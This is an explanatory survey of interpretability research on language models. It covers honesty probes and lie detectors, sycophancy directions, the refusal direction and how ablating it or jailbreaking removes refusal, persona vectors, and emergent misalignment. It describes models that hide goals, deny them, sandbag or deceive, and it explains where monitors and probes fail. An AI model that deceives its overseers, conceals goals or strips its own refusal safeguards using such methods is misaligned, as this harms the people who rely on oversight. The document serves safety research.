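The most impressive test used AuditBench, a set of models with hidden behaviors that they deny when asked. An AI investigator using the honesty vector uncovered the behavior in about 80–90% of cases. With the benchmark's original honesty-steering tool, it succeeded in about 40%, no better than without steering. In this test, steering brought out information that fine-tuning had put into the weights, whereas in the mistake scenarios the prompt contains the fact that the model should disclose.

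### Is sycophancy one thing?

Researchers disputed whether the sycophancy vector that Panickssery and colleagues made for Llama 2 did anything that fine-tuning on the same questions could not. The vector also represented sycophancy as a single property. The word usually covers both agreeing with a user's mistakes and flattering the user, and a developer who removes the first would want to keep the model's agreement with users who are right.

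In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) looked for separate directions in a model's activations for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise. If a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model agrees, even though it answers 6 to a neutral question, the agreement is sycophantic. Agreeing that 18 − 12 = 6 is genuine agreement. Praise such as "You are brilliant" counts as sycophantic whether or not the user is right. The tests used arithmetic and simple facts, and only questions that the model could answer correctly without pressure.

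In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout. It therefore seems that the early layers represent agreement in general and later layers separate agreement with a truth from agreement with a mistake, even though the model's words can be the same.

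Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered with each vector. Averaged over layers, the sycophantic-agreement vector changed sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points in Qwen3-30B and no other behavior by more than 1.0. The separation was less clean in Llama 3.1 8B, where the praise vector changed praise by 38.8 points but also changed another behavior by 7.9. The unsteered models almost never agreed with false claims about such easy questions, so these experiments mostly tested whether steering could increase sycophancy, which is less useful than reducing it. On a harder set of questions, where Qwen agreed with users' misinformation in 49.8% of its answers, the vectors remained selective but had weaker effects.

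*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. Its sycophancy vector, also a difference of averages, captured agreement in general rather than sycophancy specifically. The model it tested agreed sycophantically 93% of the time when the user wrote casually, but 5% under a neutral framing. Steering against sycophancy cut agreement with correct but difficult facts by 3% under the casual framing and by 30% under the neutral one, where there was little sycophancy to remove.

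The choice of examples may explain part of the difference. Vennemeyer and colleagues included genuine agreement among the negative examples for sycophantic agreement, which cancels at least some of what the two have in common. Contrasting agreement with disagreement doesn't cancel this overlap. Vennemeyer and colleagues also explain why cruder vectors, including a later persona vector for sycophancy, still work. Belrose showed in 2023 that a difference of averages overlaps with every linear direction that could encode the labeled property, so one vector can move several kinds of sycophancy together. A lower sycophancy score is then not enough to tell which kind has fallen, or whether honest agreement has fallen too.

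### How well do probes detect lies?

Zou and colleagues built an early lie detector from an honesty direction. On held-out examples, it distinguished cases where the model had been told to be honest from cases where it had been told to be dishonest with over 90% accuracy. They also tested it on a story in which a student with a D− has thrown away the teacher's gradebook and has to report a grade. The model first reported the D−, then claimed a B+ when they raised the stakes, and the detector's reading rose when the model lied. But the detector also reacted when the model only discussed lying, in phrases such as "say that I did better".

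Researchers usually evaluate such detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest statement. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In 2025 researchers at Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI, tested whether probes trained on instructed lies also detect lies that serve a goal. According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), they trained the probes on models instructed to be honest or deceptive, and tested them in situations such as insider trading, where the model deceived without being told to. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, count this among the studies in which truth directions generalized remarkably well.

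Probe accuracy also depends on model size. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) used probes to distinguish deceptive arguments for wrong answers from honest arguments. The probes did no better than chance on models of 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70–80% accuracy above 7 billion, and passed 90% on versions trained to reason. Boxo and colleagues then removed each direction they found and searched again, which yielded 20 directions that encode deception in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in a 14-billion-parameter one. The phrase "the honesty direction" is therefore misleading, because a probe finds only one of many.

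Different kinds of lies can also need different probes. Ying and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and ethics. A probe trained on one kind worked well on the others but failed almost completely (AUROC of about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model gives up its own answer to match a user who claims expertise. A probe trained on all the kinds together, including sycophantic lies, worked on all of them, so they shared a signal that training on ordinary true and false statements had missed. Building a separate probe for each type of deception gives mixed results. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the probe built for a given type ranked among the top three for that type in only 8 of 16 cases.

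Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models, includes lies that nobody could identify from the transcript. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), in one of its seven datasets, whether an answer is a lie depends on whether the model knows the answer to a hazardous question. A probe trained on Zou-style pairs of instructions missed these lies, as did a language model that judged the transcripts. Only a probe trained on the benchmark itself caught them. *The Geometry of Lies* proposes a direction for detecting such lies, found by comparing the model's activations on a prewritten denial after questions it can answer with those after questions nobody can answer.

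Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, report much better results on lies of this kind. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts in which the falsehood is generally plain from the context, for example because a tool's output contradicts the model's statement. They tested the probes on eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B whose own training had given them a hidden goal and a habit of denying it. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight. In one comparison, two versions denied having the same goal, one falsely and the other truthfully. The probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995, which a monitor that reads only the text could not do if the denials were worded identically.

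However, a much simpler method did about as well as the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". The median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe, so the information inside the model was also available from its output probabilities.

A probe with a high AUROC can also miss many deceptive runs when false alarms must be rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on AI agents that use tools. Its probe for falsified information had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 56.8% of deceptive runs at a threshold that set off false alarms on 2% of neutral turns. At 1% false alarms, it caught 18.9%. Monitoring millions of mostly honest actions would require a very low false-alarm rate, so these detection rates matter more than the AUROC.

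### Does an honesty direction track belief?

A probe that reliably separates honest from dishonest text may be detecting the model's belief, but it could also be detecting the instruction to lie, the subject of lying, or evidence in the text that a statement is false. *AgentDecept* illustrates the last possibility. Its probe detects falsification well, but it read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as that model processed a replay of a Gemini agent's actions. The probe therefore cannot be detecting the belief of the model that did the falsifying.

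Wording can also make a probe inaccurate. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes earlier work in which probes failed to distinguish lying from negation, because a false statement such as "The sky is green" and a negated one such as "The sky is not blue" activate similar neurons.

Ying and colleagues tested whether probes trained on ordinary truths detect literal truth or compliance with the user's expectations. They told a model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that false statements met the user's expectations and true ones violated them, and they labeled the true statements as lies. Under this labeling, a probe for literal truth should get nearly every comparison backward, with an AUROC near 0, and a probe for compliance with expectations should score near 1. The probes scored about 0.55, which fits neither explanation.

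Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, ran a related test on Gemma 3 27B. They trained a probe on yes-or-no questions to recognize factual answers, then told the model that it was opposite day and showed it two reversed answers. The probe's readings flipped, so false answers looked factual. They retrained the probe with opposite-day examples so that this instruction would no longer flip its readings. During a role-played conversation about the spiritual power of chakras, the retrained probe stayed accurate on basic science, but its readings on questions about chakras reversed.

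The same thing happened when Lampinen and colleagues replayed scripts that another model had written. The readings swung back and forth with the speaker in a script where two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious. They changed much less after science-fiction stories. Lampinen and colleagues think the representations follow the role the model is playing, and they doubt that its underlying beliefs change. If so, a lie detector built on such a direction could miss falsehoods from a model that is playing a role in which they count as true.

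Hollinsworth and colleagues ran into the same issue with a model they had trained to recommend a fictional cloud provider, but only to business customers. When the system prompt said that the user was a business customer, the probe flagged 94% of the model's denials of this goal as lies, with 2% false alarms. When the prompt said that the user was on the free tier, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials, even though the weights were the same. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona may "believe" it has no hidden goal, and warn that a probe may find nothing if a harmful persona is inactive during testing.

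That explanation is plausible, but it makes the claim about belief harder to test. For a model trained to underperform at mathematics, the probe's AUROC was only 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was working and that the model did not necessarily believe it had the goal in that context. As evidence, they used a second interpretability tool and showed that the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the context contained an example of the behavior. Without such checks, anyone could explain away a failed detection by saying that the model had no belief to detect.

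The evidence is good enough to conclude that some probes detect more than the surface of the text. But a direction that separates honest from dishonest text does not necessarily track what the model believes. Each probe needs separate evidence for that, from cases where the text stays the same and the belief differs, or where the text differs and the belief stays the same.

### What does a causal test add?

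A probe can succeed by finding only a correlation. Steering adds evidence that a direction affects behavior, provided that a random push of the same size does not have the same effect. Zou and colleagues list two further tests. If the model needs a direction, removing it should impair the behavior, and putting the direction back should restore the behavior. In their experiments on utility, meaning how good or bad a situation is, one direction steered the model well but removing it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy, evidently because the model had other ways to represent utility.

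In causal tests in *The Agent Knew* (2026), the directions that best detected an agent's false reports did not reduce them. A separate honesty direction lowered the share of false reports to 45%, compared with 67% for a random direction of the same strength. Its effect varied by report, with thirty ceasing to be lies and eleven becoming lies.

Ying and colleagues found a similar split on 1,024 factual questions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Most directions that detected only one kind of truth slightly raised the odds of correct answers, by about 5% on average. The general truth direction, which detected all kinds, lowered the odds by about 7%. They suggest that the general direction may be a blend of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence what the model writes. Even those mostly strengthened answers the model already favored and seldom turned a wrong answer into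 a right one.

Even when an intervention succeeds, its results can be misleading about what changed. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) steered an agent toward honesty at several strengths. The share of honest outcomes peaked at a strength of 2.0. At 2.5, dishonest outcomes fell further but invalid ones rose, so counting only lies would have made the stronger setting look better. The study based its labels on the agent's behavior, so it treats the agent's internal signals as predictors of what the agent will do, not as direct evidence that it intends to deceive.

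Steering also doesn't settle the question about belief. An honesty vector might make a model report what it represents as true, but it might also make the model follow honesty instructions more closely, play the role of a candid assistant, or admit to faults more readily. All of these would raise honesty scores in models that have something to hide, but their effects would differ in innocent models. A stricter test would therefore steer innocent models too and count the false confessions.

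## Is refusal governed by a single direction?

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), removing one direction from a chat model's activations stopped it from refusing most harmful requests, and adding that direction made it refuse harmless ones. This made refusal look simpler than honesty at first. Later researchers have mostly confirmed the effect but disputed that only one direction is involved.

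### The 2024 experiments

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. For each model, they subtracted the average activations on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones, then removed the resulting direction while the model answered 100 harmful requests. The unedited models refused nearly all of these requests. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals and led the models to give unsafe answers. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Since a model can drop those phrases and write nonsense, they also used a separate classifier to judge whether each answer was harmful.

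Adding the direction caused refusals in a test on 100 harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The refusal direction therefore passed both causal tests, unlike Zou and colleagues' utility direction.

Removing the refusal direction barely changed general ability. Arditi and colleagues made the removal permanent by editing the weights, which has exactly the same effect as removing the direction during every run. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics changed by at most 1.5 points. TruthfulQA was the exception. Its scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, possibly because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to what chat models refuse to discuss.

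The effect varied more between models on a second set of 159 harmful requests. The edited Qwen models complied with 78–84% of them. The edited Llama 2 models complied with only 4–23% when given their default system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), but with 61–80% without it. Llama 2 could apparently still refuse without the direction if its system prompt encouraged refusal. This protects against misuse only if the person running the model leaves the system prompt in place.

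Arditi and colleagues presented the work as proof that such a direction exists, and did not claim their method of extracting it was the best. They warned that the result might not hold for larger or proprietary models. They also left open what the direction represents, since a difference between harmful and harmless instructions could reflect "harm" or "danger" as easily as refusal.

### How many directions?

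Even if removing one direction stops refusal, removing another might too. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to search for vectors that produced refusal when added, stopped it when removed, and otherwise left the model's answers to harmless requests unchanged. Their vectors lowered TruthfulQA scores by 40% less on average than the earlier direction did, so some of the earlier side effects came from that direction's imprecision.

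They then looked for whole regions of such vectors. A cone consists of every direction that can be written as

*r* = *λ*₁*b*₁ + *λ*₂*b*₂ + … + *λ*ₙ*b*ₙ, with every *λ* ≥ 0

where the *b*'s are at right angles to one another. In a refusal cone, every mixture of the *b*'s should control refusal, so the cone contains infinitely many refusal directions. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. The wider cones contained more directions that worked poorly, especially in small models. One possible reason is that larger models have more room, as the residual stream holds 5,120 numbers per token in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

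All these directions could still act on the same mechanism. Being perpendicular doesn't rule this out, because later layers mix what earlier layers kept separate. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the activations in later layers also expressed the other less strongly. They therefore counted two directions as independent only if removing either one left the expression of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions met this stricter standard, and each reduced refusal more than a random direction did. The ones found later had weaker effects, but removing several together reduced refusal more than removing one. However, the search optimized all of them toward the same example answers, so they may be less distinct than the test suggests.

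Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, explain how both sets of results can be true. Refusal involves several directions, but they don't act as backups for one another. In four models, removing only the original kind of direction still sharply increased compliance with harmful requests. Coalson and Hong call such refusal "fail-open" because the model complies when the refusal mechanism fails. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) likewise argues that evidence that refusal has many dimensions does not show that someone must remove many of them to abliterate a model, meaning to edit refusal out of it.

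Models also refuse for reasons that have nothing to do with harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters. These included refusals of requests that involved hate speech or crime, were incomplete, were beyond the model's abilities, or treated the model as a person. The directions for the 11 kinds differed considerably, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4–0.6 and some pairs close to right angles.

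Adding any of these directions had almost the same effect on how often the models refused. The directions differed mostly in how they changed the wording. The one from requests that treat the model as human made the models stress that they are not human, and the one from incomplete requests made them express confusion. Removing a direction showed clearer differences between the kinds of refusal. Without the direction for harmful requests, the models stopped making most safety refusals but still refused roughly 30–50% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or outside their abilities. Removing a direction drawn from all 11 kinds eliminated 70–87% of refusals in a mixed test, so the kinds also share a large common component.

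This common component gives developers only crude control. Turning refusal off altogether is much easier than making a model refuse only when it should. When Joad and colleagues added any of the directions at the strengths they report, Gemma refused 92–100% of the requests it should refuse and 93–100% of the ones it should answer. They concluded that this kind of steering is unsuitable as a principled safety mechanism. Reducing mistaken refusals may be harder still. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that the activations behind refusals of harmless requests spread over more dimensions than those behind refusals of harmful ones, so removing a few directions may miss part of the problem.

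### Does refusal depend on judging harm?

Arditi and colleagues could not say whether their direction represented the decision to refuse or the harmfulness of the request. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a direction for each. At the end of the user's request, a model's activations were grouped by whether the request was harmful, and just before the model answered, they were grouped by whether it would refuse. The two groupings differ when a model accepts a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

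Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can cause a refusal, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test that would distinguish them. After a harmless request, they appended the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering toward harmfulness changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering toward refusal generally left it at "No".

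A reader of their online summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers agreed that "refusal direction" is a label for what the direction does, and that it may work by triggering the words of a refusal rather than a decision to decline. The test still shows that the two directions do different things, but if the refusal direction promotes words like "No", an unchanged "No" is weak evidence that the model's judgment of harm stayed the same.

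Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions) lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely intact. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also had little effect on the harmfulness signal. The researchers used this signal to build a monitor called Latent Guard. On one model, the monitor correctly classified 75% of harmful requests disguised by persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model built to detect unsafe requests.

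*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour at a Matched False Alarm Rate* (2026) later re-tested the approach, with much less favorable results. Part of the difficulty is that chat models refuse almost all the standard harmful requests. In 14 of 15 models, at least 95% of the harmful examples used to train the monitor were also refused, so it cannot reliably learn to tell harm from refusal. The separation between the two directions has held up better, and *HARC* (2026) reports it in five model families.

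*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) traced the origin of refusal in OLMo-3, whose developer publishes checkpoints from throughout training. The directions that represent moral content formed while the model learned to predict text, and safety training only rotated them. By contrast, the finished refusal direction had a cosine similarity of just 0.155 with its nearest equivalent before safety training, about twice the level expected by chance. Removing the refusal direction cut refusals from 25% to zero, while scores on judging right and wrong stayed about the same (0.73 versus 0.75).

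Refusal in OLMo-3 therefore seems to be a late addition that responds to a signal of harm and makes little use of the rest of the model's moral knowledge. This would explain why it is so easy to remove. It also gives some reason to doubt Belrose and Pope's fallback claim that training can instill human values, because here training added a behavior without connecting it to most of what the model represents about values. In Llama 3.1, however, refusal drew on broad moral content. Joad and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models already refused fairly often before any safety training, which suggests that the training may strengthen an existing tendency.

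### Do jailbreaks count for or against control?

Refusal is among the clearest cases of a trained behavior that depends on a simple internal feature people can manipulate, which supports Pope's claim about cognitive interventions. But the experiments removed a behavior that the models' developers had deliberately trained in. Arditi and colleagues could do this to a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $5 of computing, with a simpler method than the fine-tuning people already used for this.

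Anyone who has a model's weights can make use of its internals. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, limit how many a user sends, monitor conversations and cut off access. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, point out that none of these safeguards restrict someone who has downloaded the weights and can experiment on them without limit. Removing a model's guardrails also takes less skill than it used to. In The New York Times' *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026), Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the AI security company Alice, says that doing so was very complicated a year earlier and is now possible from a phone.

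Pope had anticipated part of this in September 2023, when he considered whether jailbreaks show that AI is hard to control. He described a contest in which developers train a model never to insult people, some users write prompts to make it do so, and the developers train it again. The model typically follows whichever technique someone applied last. Pope concluded that people control the model throughout, though different people do so at different times. He compared inferring that AI is inherently hard to control to watching ping-pong and inferring that the balls have an inherent tendency to reverse direction soon after someone hits them. In a joint essay, he and Belrose wrote that jailbreaks "are themselves an AI control method".

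Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, disagreed in a comment under Byrnes's post. He accepted that the attacker had succeeded at alignment, but said that the developer had failed, because the developer wanted a model that would never produce racist text, whatever its input, and a little adversarial pressure was enough to make it do so. He thought this was partly because models keep tendencies from their original training on web text, and that removing these is part of the developer's job. Another commenter defended the essay, arguing that a human has to carry out the jailbreak, so the AI has not escaped human control by itself.

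The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works, agrees with Marks and makes a stronger claim. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* lists jailbreaks among the early signs that the technology is very hard to control. MIRI notes that users often find them within hours of a model's release, and regards them as evidence that a friendly persona hides much behavior that nobody understands.

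Pope and Marks answer different questions. Pope asks whether a model resists human direction, and jailbreaks are poor evidence that it does. The refusal experiments fit his account closely, since the models did what the most recent intervention made them do. Marks asks whether a developer can give a model a behavior that lasts when other people push against it. The same experiments are discouraging on that question, especially for a developer who releases the weights and cannot intervene again. The comparison to a ping-pong ball fails here because, unlike the ball, a model trained to refuse is supposed to resist whoever acts on it next.

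Keeping the weights private helps, but users can change a model's activation along the refusal direction without seeing the weights. Arditi and colleagues studied a string of text that made a small Qwen model comply with harmful requests when added to them. The string drew the model's attention away from the request and toward itself, and activation along the refusal direction dropped to about the level of a harmless request. Coalson and Hong tested six very different jailbreaks and found that all of them lowered this activation, by as much as 83%. Reblitz-Richardson found that the reasoning that GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, writes before it answers can also make it more or less likely to refuse, which weakens the argument that a model never jailbreaks itself.

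### Can training make refusal harder to remove?

Even if Marks is right that developers failed, better training might fix the problem. The method in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) suppresses the refusal direction at random during training, so the model has to learn to refuse without it. Suppressing it too rarely leaves the model vulnerable, while suppressing it too often makes the model start refusing harmless requests.

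Coalson and Hong extend this idea to several directions. They find a refusal direction, suppress it, and train the model to refuse without it. They then find the new refusal direction and repeat the process with all the earlier ones suppressed. Across five models, this lowered the success rate of six jailbreaks by 90–97%, and the models still answered 88.5% of benign requests on average. These jailbreaks all worked through the prompt, so the results are little evidence of how well the models would resist someone who can edit the weights.

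A single direction may control refusal partly because developers teach models to refuse in such uniform ways. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) compared models trained on refusals with 8 different openings and with 16. Removing a refusal direction lowered the refusal rate by up to 55 percentage points with 8 openings and up to 37.5 with 16. *HARC* instead proposes coupling the harmfulness and refusal directions during training, so that a jailbreak can't easily suppress refusal while the model still detects harm.

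Brugere and colleagues tested defenses specifically against people who hold the weights. Their own method, INSEP, makes the refusal direction harder to find. Someone looking for it compares activations on harmful and harmless requests, so INSEP trains the model to reduce

*d* = (difference between the two averages)² / (sum of the two variances)

where the averages and variances are those of the projections on the direction. When *d* is small, the two groups overlap and their difference reveals little about refusal. The training also penalizes changes in the model's answers, so that it continues to refuse harmful requests and help with ordinary ones.

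INSEP had the best average score of seven defenses on each of the eight models tested, which had 1 to 14 billion parameters. The scoring considered whether answers were coherent and direct, because a harm classifier would also count gibberish as safe. But Brugere and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, which was undoing safety training well before anyone identified a refusal direction. INSEP therefore blocks one low-effort attack, and someone with the weights can still try others.

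These methods also haven't clearly changed the models that developers release. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* compared recent open models from four families with their predecessors and found that refusal had not become uniformly harder to remove.

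## Can a model's character traits be monitored and shifted?

Researchers found the refusal direction by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. Persona vectors extend this method to any character trait that someone can describe. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi (who had led the refusal experiments) and colleagues introduced them in 2025 through a research program at Anthropic. They proposed using the vectors when choosing training data, during training, and while the model answers.

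### From a description to a vector

A developer starts with the trait's name and a short description. A strong language model turns these into pairs of instructions, one telling a model to show the trait and the other to avoid it. It also writes questions whose answers could show the trait. For "evil", *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) includes a question about what to do after finding a neighbor's lost wallet full of cash.

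The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. A judge, usually the language model GPT-4.1-mini, then scores each answer from 0 to 100 against a rubric. The rubric for evil covers whether the answer actively seeks to harm, manipulate or cause suffering. *Persona Matters* (2026) follows Chen and colleagues in keeping only answers that score at least 50 for coherence and at least 50 for the intended trait or its opposite. Finally, the researcher subtracts average activations as in contrastive activation addition, but averages over every token of the remaining answers instead of using a single answer letter. This gives one vector per layer.

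Chen and colleagues worked with two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and focused on the traits of evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). To measure a trait, they asked the model 20 open-ended questions ten times each and averaged the judge's 200 scores.

The method needs a model that will produce responses showing the trait. When Zeng and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20b for evil answers, it refused, so they had no evil responses to average. They instead took the vector from a publicly available fine-tuned version that was less likely to refuse and added it to the original model. The original model's evil score rose to 61.6 at the best setting, so it still responded to the vector even though safety training had blocked the usual way of finding it. In some answers, however, the model dropped the evil behavior partway through its written reasoning.

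Such directions seem to form before safety training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors taken from early checkpoints of OLMo-3, when it was still learning to predict text, could steer the finished model. Refusal appeared late in OLMo-3's training, but these traits were already present, and later training could strengthen or suppress them. The method is also easy enough to repeat on a large scale, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied it to 240 traits.

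The simplest use of a vector is to predict a trait before the model answers, by projecting the model's activations onto the vector after the model processes the prompt. *Neural Transparency* (2025) tested this with system prompts that called for a trait at five levels of intensity, and the projections rose roughly in line with the level. This was an easy test, because anyone reading the prompts could have made the same prediction. Projections are more useful when the prompt doesn't reveal the trait, which can happen after fine-tuning.

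### How narrow training changes broad behavior

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They used the term "emergent misalignment" for general bad behavior caused by training on a narrow kind of bad behavior.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect in models trained on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a version of GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

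They looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many parts, called features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has its own direction. They selected the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most after the bad training. They then steered with each one and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

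The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which is active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on role-play jailbreaks. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. In both cases, Wang and colleagues limited the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent.

They suggest that GPT-4o had learned many characters from its training text, including malicious ones. Gradient descent can easily make bad car advice more likely by strengthening a malicious character, but this also strengthens the character's other habits. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature could make an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, or bring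 a misaligned model's rate back to near normal. They searched a million web documents for the features' origins and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Other directions can also counter the effect. Herbster and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Steering with their honesty vector, taken from the model before this training, lowered the rate and partly restored the model's alignment score.

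Emergent misalignment challenges Belrose's confidence in gradient descent. The algorithm made the training answers more likely, as intended, and nobody tricked it. But the model also generalized in a way that the training objective did not require, and nobody had expected this, even with access to every weight.

The repair supports her side, though. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the insecure-code-trained GPT-4o on secure code, and 35 small training steps cut misaligned answers to about 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, cutting them to 0.5%. This was ordinary white-box optimization, and it did not require knowing that a toxic persona feature existed. They caution that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to reverse.

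### Can a monitor catch the change during training?

Wang and colleagues also tested the toxic persona feature as an early warning of misalignment. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the model's misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only when about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. However, the researchers already knew which feature to watch because they had studied clearly misaligned models.

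Chen and colleagues had reported a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a persona vector and how strongly the model then showed the trait. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested whether such shifts could serve as an alarm. They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and, every ten steps, averaged the activations on 115 neutral prompts. The shift along a trait's unit direction *d* is

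Δ*s* = (*h̄*(now) − *h̄*(start)) · *d*

They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its answers to a set of test questions were misaligned. They then fitted predictors to estimate this percentage from the shifts, and tested them on 468 checkpoints from datasets not used for fitting.

| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits together | 1.8% | 2.0% |
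| "Evil" persona vector alone | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Overall size of the shift in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The evil vector caught nearly all the dangerous checkpoints but also flagged a quarter of the safe ones, possibly because harmless training moves a model too. A separate test used the same questions with either good or dangerous answers. Training on the good answers moved Llama 72% as far as training on the dangerous ones across seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. Measuring all seven shows the pattern of the movement as well as its size. The choice of traits mattered, because a monitor built from seven traits such as humor and formality missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints.

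Even the best monitor gave little advance warning. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, it flagged four before the behavior crossed the threshold, 16 at the same checkpoint, and four afterward. It also needed examples of the failure from similar models. When Nghiem and colleagues applied the seven-trait predictor to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint. Refitting it on that model's own training runs cut the miss rate to 16.4%. The monitor is therefore useful mainly for deciding, with little compute, when to run fuller tests.

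### Can it flag bad data before training?

Chen and colleagues proposed projecting each dataset onto the persona vectors and flagging those with suspicious projections, so that developers could find harmful data before training on it.

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, gave this idea a hard test with false but harmless data. They picked 12 recent events whose outcomes Qwen3.6-27B clearly knew, and had a model write two sets of training answers asserting a false outcome for each. For the first set, they instructed the writer model to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. For the second, they described a world in which the false outcome had really happened. They removed these instructions before training, leaving only ordinary questions and answers.

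For 11 of the 12 events, answers written under instruction made the model more misaligned than those written from the imagined world. A safety classifier and a judge that read the text flagged at most 2.2% of any false dataset. The persona vectors were more sensitive and gave both kinds of false data higher readings than true data for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness. But the readings for the two kinds were about equal, so the vectors detected the falsehood without indicating how much misalignment it would cause.

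A truthfulness probe did track the misalignment, although only after training. Among the models trained on the instructed answers, those that still represented the true outcome as true while stating the false one were the most misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 on Betley's questions. The activations therefore contained a useful warning that the persona vectors missed. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues add that persona vectors can reveal only the traits someone has thought to include.

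### Adding the unwanted trait during training

Chen and colleagues also proposed preventative steering, which adds the unwanted trait's vector to the activations during fine-tuning to keep the model from learning the trait. If the training answers are evil, ordinary training changes the weights to move the activations in the evil direction. With the vector added, the activations are already further along that direction, so the weights do not have to change to produce the trait. The developer removes the vector when training ends.

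At higher steering strengths, training lowers the model's own projection on the vector instead of raising it. Suppose that evil answers are easiest to predict when the activations have a projection of 5, and that the model's own projection is 2. Ordinary training will raise the model's projection. If the developer adds 3, the total is already 5, so changing the model's projection would not make the answers easier to predict. If the developer adds 6, the total is 8, and training lowers the model's projection.

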